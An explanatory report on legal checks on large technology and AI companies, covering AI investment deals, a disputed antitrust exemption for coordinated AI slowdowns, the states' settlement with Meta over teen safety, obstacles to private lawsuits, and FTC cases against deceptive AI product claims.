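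FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for a developer to switch cloud providers, and give investors access to sensitive information about a company they also compete with. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's competition authority also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

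These deals are hard to challenge because they also help new companies compete. Anthropic could not easily have paid for its computing power without outside money, and Google's search engine would face less competitive pressure without strong AI developers. The Clayton Act's test for acquisitions also applies to minority stakes, but these benefits make a violation harder to prove.

In the Google search case, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 making Google sell its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic. It later asked only for advance notice of new investments. Judge Amit Mehta rejected even that, because it had no connection to Google's illegal search contracts.

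### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. He warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. The case for coordination is that a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors while the danger remains.

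A company can lawfully decide on its own to slow development, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that under antitrust law competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

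That decision leaves room for other kinds of safety cooperation. Developers that share information about a security flaw, or agree on a common test for dangerous abilities, can still compete on price and quality. But an agreement not to train a more capable model for a year restricts competition in the main thing they sell. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation or whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection.

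FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, argued that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

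This suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which could let the largest developers divide up the market or delay products for profit. It is less reasonable for an exemption that expires after a fixed period, covers only specified dangerous abilities and puts a government body in charge of the talks. But even a narrow agreement could protect the leading companies if it stopped smaller developers from catching up.

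Private plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies actually agreed to slow down. Public statements by several executives in favor of a slowdown would not be enough, and companies may lawfully ask Congress for an exemption.

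If such an agreement existed and cost 40 million subscribers $10 each, triple damages would be $1.2 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A promise from Ferguson not to sue would not bind private plaintiffs, so developers that want full protection need an act of Congress. An existing law limits damages for some registered joint research projects to the actual loss, but it generally does not cover agreements that restrict the research each company does on its own.

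## How did the states obtain up to $17.1 billion from Meta?

State consumer-protection law has produced the largest settlement with a big technology company so far, while the federal monopoly cases have produced no fines. On August 26, 2026, eight days after a jury trial opened in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion and to limit how long teenagers can spend on Facebook and Instagram. The states had evidence from inside the company and could seek a penalty for each violation, but Meta did not settle until the trial had begun.

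### From the investigation to the trial

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. The reports prompted an investigation led by eight attorneys general from both parties, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Nearly every attorney general in the country cooperated, according to *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement* (Alaska Department of Law, 2026).

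In October 2023 a large group of states sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public about how safe its apps were, deliberately designed features that made young people use them compulsively, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led the case and relied on their own consumer laws for the deception and design claims. Twenty-nine states brought the data claim under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

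In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' claims in Meta's favor without a trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found genuine disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users. She also ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements on parental notice and consent, which left Meta with one fewer defense to offer the jury.

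In New Mexico's own child-safety case, a jury ordered Meta earlier in 2026 to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law. Later rulings brought the total to $942 million, by Fortune's count, and in August the court also issued a five-year order governing Meta's conduct. The $25 billion award in October came in New Mexico's separate privacy case.

The Oakland trial opened on August 18 with the four lead states as plaintiffs. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's internal studies found that harmful experiences were much more common among young users than it admitted publicly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). A week later, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break," a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him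 of promoting it publicly even though few teenagers used it.

Meta signed the settlement on the day Mosseri began testifying. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the next day, after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. She found the settlement "fair, reasonable, and equitable," as The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reported.

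### Why the reported totals differ

News reports put the settlement at between $17 billion and $18 billion. The terms filed with the court, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail, explain most of the difference.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten installments | $11.66bn | $16.68bn |
| Claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46bn | $0.46bn |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.075bn | $0.075bn |
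| Total | $12.19bn | $17.21bn |

Without the legal costs, the totals are $12.12 billion and $17.14 billion, which round to the figures the states announced.

Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed, and listed 52 attorneys general as participants. The states counted 51 because they left out Texas, which made a separate agreement. That agreement settles Texas's child-safety claims for more than $1 billion and imposes similar limits on teenagers' use. Meta's total probably includes Texas's money and the ten installments but not the two smaller payments. If so, Texas would get about $1 billion guaranteed and another $0.3 billion subject to conditions, which fits what the state announced. Only Florida and New Mexico have no part in either deal.

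About 30% of the money depends on Meta's competitors. A state gets its share of that 30% only if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by comparable time limits, night blocks and age checks. Any of them that makes more than $10 billion a year in profit must also owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. If these conditions are not met for a state within ten years, Meta keeps that state's share.

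Most of the settlement is not strictly a fine. The states must report to the tax authorities that at least half of the payments are restitution and remediation, which may allow Meta to deduct that part from its taxable income. Suggested uses of the money include crisis lines, after-school programs and phone-free school zones.

### What the payments are worth today

Payment over ten years reduces the real cost to Meta. Suppose the company paid $12 billion in ten equal installments of $1.2 billion, at the end of each year, and a dollar due in a year's time was worth 5% less than one today. The value today would be

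1.2/1.05 + 1.2/1.05² + … + 1.2/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $9.3 billion.

That is about 17 days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The actual schedule is faster. The first installment of $1.17 billion was due by September 26, 2026, the second is due on January 15, 2027, and one of the remaining eight is due each January through 2035. Discounted at the same 5% rate, the installments are worth $9.7 billion. The legal costs and the Cambridge Analytica payment bring the total to about $10.2 billion if Meta pays both promptly. That equals about 19 days of Meta's revenue, or two months of its profit. If Meta can earn 10% a year on its money, the total falls to $8.8 billion.

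Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion for the agreement in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the competitors accepted the conditions immediately, the multistate deal would be worth at most about $14.4 billion at the 5% rate.

If Meta can deduct half of the guaranteed payments at the 21% federal tax rate, it would save roughly another $1.1 billion.

### What Meta must change

By default, teenagers in the participating states will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps will lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and when their daily use reaches 60 and 90 minutes, mute most notifications during school hours, and hide the number of likes. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement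 with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and may not make further misleading statements about its safety features.

Messaging and videos at least 22 minutes long don't count toward the two-hour limit, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can still watch a long video.

The limits only work if Meta knows which users are teenagers, so it must check the age of every user in the participating states within a year. If it buys a commercial age-checking tool, the tool may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 or 17. Meta's own tools are allowed more mistakes at first. Meta must put new users who claim to be adults on teenagers' settings after 14 days unless it has assessed their age.

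An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. This auditor should have an easier job than Facebook's auditor had under the 2012 FTC order, because anyone can test whether an account locks after two hours.

The time limit and night block last only five years unless competitors adopt similar ones. If they do, Meta's commitment extends to ten years, the limit falls to one hour per app, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. AI chatbots and video games do not count as competitors for this purpose, even though teenagers might move to them when Instagram locks them out.

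### Why this case paid

The insiders' evidence suited a deception claim well, because such a claim did not require proof that Instagram had made any particular teenager ill. A company can usually defend a design choice as a reasonable trade-off, but it's harder to explain a public statement that its own research contradicts. James Steyer, head of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought Meta settled because of "devastating evidence" at the trial and pending legislation in California, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

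The possible penalties were enormous because state laws impose them per violation. In a court filing, Meta put its exposure in the trial at up to $1.4 trillion. Reaching that total at $5,000 a violation, the maximum in New Mexico, would take 280 million violations. Legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such an award was unlikely, if not impossible. But even a much smaller possible loss could give Meta reason to settle. For example, a one-in-eight chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $12.5 billion, more than the guaranteed payments are worth today.

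Because so many states acted together, Meta could settle nearly all of their claims at once. If it had kept fighting, the other states' trials would have followed the one in Oakland, and each verdict against Meta would have made the next case more expensive to settle. New Mexico's jury awarded almost $180 per resident. At that rate, the 47 states and the District of Columbia, with about 285 million people, would have received around $50 billion. They settled for about $43 per resident guaranteed and at most $60.

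That discount is large, but a state that settles avoids the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. The discount is harder to defend for the Cambridge Analytica claims, which the settlement resolves for about $1.60 per resident. New Mexico's privacy award two months later was thousands of times larger per resident. An appeal may well reduce that award, and the states could not have foreseen it in August.

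The trial seems to have mainly affected the timing of the settlement. Meta and the states had negotiated for more than two years but reached terms only once witnesses were testifying in public. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was still expected to testify. A verdict against Meta could also have helped the thousands of individuals and school districts with similar lawsuits, which the settlement does not resolve. By settling without admitting anything, Meta kept the agreement itself from becoming evidence of liability in those cases.

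The FTC could not have done this with Section 5 alone. COPPA lets the agency seek penalties for a first offense, but that law does not cover teenagers.

### What critics dislike about the deal

Some critics object that the trial ended before a jury decided whether Meta's design harmed children, which Meta denies. A verdict would have answered that question, at least for the four lead states. But years of appeals might have followed, while the settlement requires changes within months.

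The payment is also small for a company of Meta's size. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's shares were up about 1.5% by midday on the day of the announcement. As with the $5 billion penalty in 2019, the rise may show only that investors had feared worse. The conduct terms could cost Meta more than the payments if teenagers spend much less time viewing ads, though nobody can estimate that yet.

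Age checks burden people the settlement is not meant to protect. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, warned that all users would face "invasive age assurance" and that the limits ignore what individual children need, according to Stateline's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*. The agreement partly addresses the privacy objection by requiring Meta to delete data collected only for age checks when it no longer needs that data. It does less to address the effect on speech, since an adult who refuses a check may end up with a teenager's restrictions. The accuracy targets also penalize Meta for treating teenagers as adults, which gives it a reason to err by treating adults as teenagers.

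The privacy group EPIC thinks the settlement neglects the "abusive underlying data practices" that EPIC blames for the harm, and it calls for further action on them in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The option of a feed without personalized recommendations helps a little, but only if teenagers or their parents choose it.

The most unusual term makes some of the money depend on whether Meta's competitors come under the same rules. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for this term and describes it as a bounty that a company pays state officials to impose particular rules on its rivals. Meta replies that teenagers move easily between apps, so limits on one app send users to another. That is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't explain why the states'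 payment should depend on them. An attorney general negotiating with YouTube now has a financial reason to ask for Meta's terms even if different ones would protect children better.

### What has happened since August

About a month after Meta settled, TikTok reached a similar agreement with Alabama, with some of the same language. Part of the money is again conditional. Alabama gets $116.2 million at the start and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. The full $300 million would be a little under $60 per resident, close to the most that Meta would pay per resident. Keller objects that the conditional payment gives Alabama a stake in persuading other states to settle.

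Meta's conditional payments also depend on YouTube and Snapchat accepting comparable limits, so one state's deal with TikTok only partly meets the conditions. Texas had also planned to take TikTok to trial in the fall over child safety.

Most of Meta's own changes are not due yet. The company has until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and until about the end of February 2027 to introduce most of the other limits, so the first evidence on whether teenagers use the apps less will come after that.

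## Why is it hard for private plaintiffs to sue a large technology company?

Someone who loses a small sum to a technology company can rarely afford to sue alone, and contract terms and court rules often prevent customers from suing together. Plaintiffs who reach a jury can win. Since August 2025, California juries have found against Google in one case, Meta in another, and both companies in a third. But the companies have contested all three verdicts, and the award against Google is only about $4 per user before legal fees.

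Suppose a million people, including Ana, each pay a large platform $50 for a privacy feature, for a total of $50 million. The company promises to stop using subscribers' photos to target advertising but keeps using them. The states could cover nearly every American user in one settlement with Meta, but Ana has to bring her own lawsuit.

### Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

Ana's first problem is probably the terms of service she accepted. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class-action waiver makes each customer bring a claim alone. The law professor Imre Szalai found in 2019 that 81 of the 100 largest US companies used arbitration clauses with consumers, and estimated that more than 826 million such agreements were in force, more than two for every American.

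California courts used to strike down many of these waivers when the sums were small, because a company could otherwise take a little money from many people at almost no risk. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides California's rule. AT&T had charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free, according to Quimbee's *AT&T Mobility, LLC v. Concepcion*. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked what rational lawyer would take the Concepcions' case for a share of $30.22.

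Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to a federal antitrust claim. A group of merchants accused American Express of using monopoly power to charge them high fees. The expert evidence would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps $1 million, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS class arbitration waiver is enforceable*. Any one merchant could recover at most $12,850, or $38,550 after tripling. SCOTUSblog's *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant* reports that the Court still enforced the class arbitration waiver, by a vote of five to three. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the merchants still had a right to pursue the claim even if it was not worth the expense. Justice Elena Kagan objected that a monopolist could now use its market power to impose a contract that protected it from antitrust law.

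Few people arbitrate small claims. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, published a study of six financial markets. It found about 600 arbitration cases a year between 2010 and 2012, some filed by companies, and only about 25 a year in which a consumer claimed $1,000 or less. Over a slightly longer period, class settlements in consumer finance covered an average of about 32 million people a year. The study did not cover technology companies, but their customers have no obvious reason to arbitrate small claims more often.

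Companies defend arbitration as cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, calls it a "fast, fair, and efficient alternative to litigation" in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* and disputes the idea that people cannot arbitrate modest claims individually. AT&T's clause had generous terms. The company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous, and a customer who won more than its last settlement offer received at least $7,500. Under those terms, Ana might get her $50 back just by complaining, years before a class action could pay her anything.

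That is a good outcome for Ana but a weak deterrent for the company. If 1% of its customers complain and each gets a full refund, the company returns $500,000 and keeps $49.5 million. Many clauses are less generous than AT&T's. If Ana has to pay a filing fee of more than $50, she will sensibly give up. Even without a fee, the afternoon she spends preparing the claim may be worth more to her than the money she lost. Most people with a small loss and an arbitration clause drop their claim at this point.

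### Mass arbitration

Around 2018, some law firms began to use arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. A firm advertises for customers with the same complaint and files thousands of individual claims at once. The company usually has to pay most of the fees for each case. If 20,000 customers file claims against a platform and it owes $1,500 in fees on each, it owes $30 million before any hearing, whereas refunding each customer $50 would cost $1 million in total.

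This makes even a $50 claim worth something, and large companies have reacted in different ways. Amazon faced about 75,000 claims that its Echo speakers had recorded people without permission, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue in court. The game company Valve did the same in 2024. Samsung faced about 35,000 claims over facial recognition and refused to pay roughly $4 million in arbitration fees. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a judge had been wrong to make it pay.

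More often, companies rewrite the arbitration clause. Some require each customer to attend an informal meeting before filing. Others have arbitrators hear a few cases at a time while the rest wait. Verizon's clause allowed ten at a time, and in 2022 a California judge refused to enforce it after calculating that resolving 2,712 customers' claims could take about 156 years. In 2024 a federal appeals court also rejected the rules that Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, had chosen for mass claims.

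Companies fairly complain that in mass arbitration, a law firm can file thousands of claims without checking them and extract a settlement just from the threat of fees. The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider, has responded by charging a single initial fee for a whole group of claims. That reduces the pressure on companies to settle, whether the claims are good or bad.

### Proving a concrete harm

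If a platform's terms have no arbitration clause, a user can go to court. A federal court will hear the case only if the user has "standing," which requires a concrete injury that the company caused and that the court can remedy. A breach of the law is not enough by itself, even if Congress has given people a right to sue over it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, put an alert on people's files when their names resembled those on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing one of these alerts. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each.

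The Supreme Court ruled five to four that, of the 8,185 people TransUnion had falsely flagged as possible terrorists, only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue over the alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside TransUnion had seen it during the period the case covered. The Court compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The dissenters thought that violating a right Congress had given each person was injury enough, and that the people wrongly flagged ran a real risk of harm.

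Ana passes this test easily because she lost money. Someone who used the privacy feature during a free trial might not, especially if the company stored their photos but never used them. The ruling therefore matters most in cases about data, where a company can break its promises to millions of people without causing them a measurable loss.

Judges do not always require a financial loss. In the case over the period-tracking app Flo, Judge James Donato found a concrete injury to users' "time-honored right to control access to their private information," even if the companies had later made the data anonymous. But plaintiffs must show that the company obtained private information. In October 2026, another California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over data from the state's motor vehicle department. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*,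 the drivers had not shown that Meta obtained any personal or embarrassing information. State courts can set their own rules on standing, so a plaintiff who fails the federal test may still be able to sue in state court.

### Turning one claim into a million

Ana needs a class action because a share of $50 is too little to pay a lawyer. A judge must first certify the class. The class must be too large for everyone to join the case individually, its members must share common questions, and Ana's claim must be typical of theirs. She and her lawyers must also be able to represent the class properly. If the class seeks damages, the common questions must outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be the best way to decide the dispute.

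The platform would try to show that its customers differ, perhaps by arguing that some read a blog post explaining how it used photos or that some bought the feature for another reason. If the judge agrees that a jury would have to consider each customer separately, the case can't proceed as a class action. Ana would still have a valid claim for $50, but no lawyer to pursue it.

Flo's users overcame this objection because they had all seen the same privacy promises. The defendants pointed to news articles that might have told some users about the data sharing. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) that the defendants had "made no effort" to show that a meaningful share of users had read them. Ana's case has the same strength if the company made the same promise to everybody.

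Putting a value on the harm can also be difficult, though it is easier in Ana's case because everyone paid $50. Daily Journal's *Meta class bid turns on value of health data* (2026) reported that a judge in another privacy case asked how anyone could reliably value a product that has no market. Still, in November 2026 a federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

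Certification strengthens the customers' bargaining position because it raises the platform's possible loss from $50 to $50 million. The loss could be much larger under a law that sets a fixed sum for each victim. At $5,000 each, a million customers could claim $5 billion, and a company that thinks it has a 95% chance of winning would still face an expected loss of $250 million. Business groups argue that this pressures innocent companies to settle weak cases. Their argument is strongest when the fixed sum is far larger than any real loss, and much weaker when customers only want their money back.

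### Section 230 and the move to product design

Ana's claim concerns the platform's own promise. If she had instead lost $50 to a fake shop that advertised there, the platform would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. She could sue the shop if she could find it, but her claim against the platform would probably fail.

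Section 230 lets websites host posts from millions of people without checking each one for legal risk. Without it, platforms might delete anything that attracted a complaint. But it also means platforms can earn money from harmful content and have little legal reason to remove it.

Plaintiffs have found a way around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a car that reached 123 miles per hour sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, alleging that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim was about how Snap had designed its app, not about anything a user had posted.

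Plaintiffs in social media addiction cases use the same approach. They challenge features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications rather than particular videos. The companies answer that content and design are inseparable, because an endless feed of dull posts would not be addictive. This argument has some merit, but it is too broad. Almost every feature of a social network presents content in some way, so Section 230 would protect nearly every design choice the companies make.

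### Years of unpaid work

Even with a certified class, Ana needs lawyers who can match the platform's resources. Lawyers in consumer class actions usually work on contingency, taking a share of any recovery and nothing if they lose. They also pay for experts and other expenses during the case.

One-third of a $50 million recovery would give Ana's lawyers a fee of about $16.7 million. If they see a one-in-four chance of recovering the full amount, their expected fee is about $4.2 million. They would also recover their litigation costs only if they win. In the Flo case, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for up to $3.6 million in such costs on top of their fee, according to Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* (2025). Ana's lawyers could therefore work for years for an expected return that barely covers costs of that size. Even a good claim worth $50 million in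 total may be too small to interest them.

Plaintiffs spend much of their money finding out what happened. The company holds the evidence, so they have to obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. For the Flo trial, the computer scientist Serge Egelman tested old versions of the app, took apart their code and examined the source code that Flo had handed over. The defendants had their own experts. Donato halted the plaintiffs' first attempt to certify a class because the two sides had presented so many experts and requests to exclude them.

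Delay helps the company, as it does with government fines. Google users sued in 2020 over data the company collected after they had switched off a tracking setting. They won a verdict in September 2025, and Google filed a notice of appeal a year later, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). A company with Google's income can pay its lawyers throughout, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have to finance the whole case themselves.

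Before a judge certifies the class, the company could also offer Ana $5,000 to drop the case and keep quiet. That is a hundred times her loss, and a judge generally does not have to approve the deal. The other customers would get nothing and might never learn what her lawyers had found. Snap and TikTok settled the first Los Angeles addiction case shortly before trial without disclosing the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the companies thought the evidence was.

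Class settlements are public and need a judge's approval, but they may pay users very little. In August 2026 an appeals court approved a $62 million settlement over Google's collection of location data that gives users no money. It pays the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organizations, because paying every user directly would be "infeasible," according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. The cost to Google may still deter some misconduct, but such a settlement supports the companies' complaint that class actions mainly benefit lawyers.

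Judges have started to question lawyers' fees. In October 2026 one rejected an $85 million fee request from lawyers in a $700 million consumer settlement with Google because their billing records were "utterly lacking" in detail, according to Law360's *Google Users' $85M Fee Ask Stalls Over 'Utterly Lacking' Bill*. The lawyers may try again. Closer scrutiny leaves more money for users, but if judges cut fees too far, fewer lawyers will risk a long case.

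### Three verdicts against Google and Meta

| Case | Verdict | People covered | Sum | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flo Health users v. Meta | August 2025, illegal eavesdropping | Up to about 1.6 million | Not yet set in December 2025; up to about $8bn | Judge upheld the verdict in September 2025; Meta prepared to appeal |
| Google users v. Google | September 2025, invasion of privacy | About 98 million | $425.7m | Judge upheld the verdict in 2026; Google appealed in September |
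| Young woman v. Meta and YouTube | 2026, harmful design | One | $6m | Judge upheld the verdict in June 2026; both companies appealed in July |

In the Google case, users had turned off the "Web & App Activity" setting, but the company still collected anonymized data about what they did in other companies' apps. The jury rejected Google's argument that users had consented. It awarded $425,651,947, far below the $31 billion the users had sought (The Star, *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties*, 2026). The award equals about nine hours of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. In August 2026 the judge gave the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million (Law360, *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*), which leaves about $3 for each user.

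The plaintiffs also asked Judge Richard Seeborg to make Google give up $2.36 billion in profit that they attributed to the misconduct. He refused in *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), finding that damages were an adequate remedy and that the plaintiffs had not properly supported their estimate. If the estimate was right, Google will keep more than four-fifths of that profit even if it loses its appeal.

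Seeborg also declined to ban the data collection or make Google delete what it had gathered. He reasoned that the violation lay in misleading users, and Google had since changed its disclosure to tell them that it can collect data not linked to their accounts "regardless of these settings." So the verdict made Google describe its practice more honestly but did not make it stop, which helps users who read the disclosure but changes little for everyone else.

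Google also objected to the result. It argued that the case depended on individual circumstances and asked Judge Seeborg to break up the class, which would have erased the verdict. When Google tried again to overturn the verdict, the judge replied that "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026).

The Flo case covers far fewer people but could cost much more. New users of the app had to answer questions about their periods and whether they wanted to get pregnant. Flo promised to keep this information confidential, but software from Google and Meta inside the app sent some of it to those companies. Google settled for $48 million two weeks before the trial, and Flo settled for $8 million during it, leaving Meta as the only defendant. Meta's expert testified that app developers decide which events the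 software records, but the jury took only about three hours to find Meta liable.

California's eavesdropping law sets damages of up to $5,000 per violation, so plaintiffs do not have to work out what the data was worth. *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) estimates that there are 1.6 million possible claimants. If that is right, the total could reach $8 billion, or about 4% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The jury in the Google case had no fixed sum to apply and valued the harm at about $4.34 per user. The amounts per person differ more than a thousandfold, mostly because of the statute rather than the sensitivity of the data. In December 2025, Donato was still pressing both sides to identify as many class members as possible, according to *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'* (Swift, 2025).

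People who used Flo can also share the $59.5 million in settlements with Google, Flo and Flurry, an analytics company. After fees and costs, each would get only about $3 if all 12 to 13 million users claimed. The settlement administrator expected only 6% of class members to claim, which Donato called a "failure." At that rate, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected payments to average $25 to $96.

The Los Angeles plaintiff did not need a class action because her injury was serious enough to justify its own trial. She was a young woman who alleged that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed her by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The $6 million verdict is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases are waiting,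 and 1,000 verdicts of that size would cost $6 billion. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), and the appeals could decide how far design claims can avoid Section 230.

All three cases avoided the barriers that would probably stop Ana. None went to arbitration, partly because the main US terms of Google and Facebook have long sent disputes to California courts. All three challenged the companies' own conduct rather than users' posts. And each had a large enough potential payout to attract lawyers, because of a huge class, a fixed sum per victim or one severe injury. Ana's case has the first two advantages only if her platform has no arbitration clause, and its $50 million total may still be too little to attract lawyers. Private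 suits against AI developers face the same obstacles, and a chatbot company can include an arbitration clause in its terms from the start.

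## How has the FTC used its powers on AI companies?

Arbitration clauses do not bind the FTC, so it can act for chatbot customers who cannot sue together. It has mostly pursued small firms that made false claims about AI products, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has paid it a fine. In October 2026, it demanded documents from both companies about recent safety incidents. Even if it proves they broke Section 5, it probably could not fine them for a first offense.

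### False claims about AI products

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the targets as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Rytr and FBA Machine. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the cases made clear that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books," according to Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024).

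DoNotPay claimed that its chatbot had the expertise of a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether this was true, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle.

Ascend, Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold customers online stores that AI software was supposed to make profitable. The FTC alleged that FBA Machine guaranteed substantial income and defrauded its customers of more than $15 million. AI was mainly a selling point, and the same scheme would work with any fashionable technology. The FTC could seek the money because it has a trade rule on business opportunities like these.

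The agency kept bringing such cases after the change of administration in January 2025. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC now brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about those capabilities. The table lists some of the main cases.

| Company | Year announced | What the FTC objected to | Money |
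|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | 2024 | Guaranteed income from AI-run online stores | $15.7m judgment, partly suspended |
| DoNotPay | 2024 | Claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer | $193,000 |
| Rytr | 2024 | Tool that could write fake reviews | None |
| accessiBe | 2025 | Claim that AI could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1m |
| Workado | 2025 | Exaggerated accuracy of a detector of AI-written text | None |
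| Air AI | 2025 | False earnings and refund claims to small businesses | $18m judgment |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | 2026 | Claim to target ads using overheard conversations | $930,000 |

A company can pay much less than the judgment against it. For example, the FTC suspended part of the judgment against FBA Machine because the defendants could not afford to pay it all.

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited tests in which it was 53% accurate on ordinary text. The company had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. Workado paid nothing and only had to stop making false or unsupported claims.

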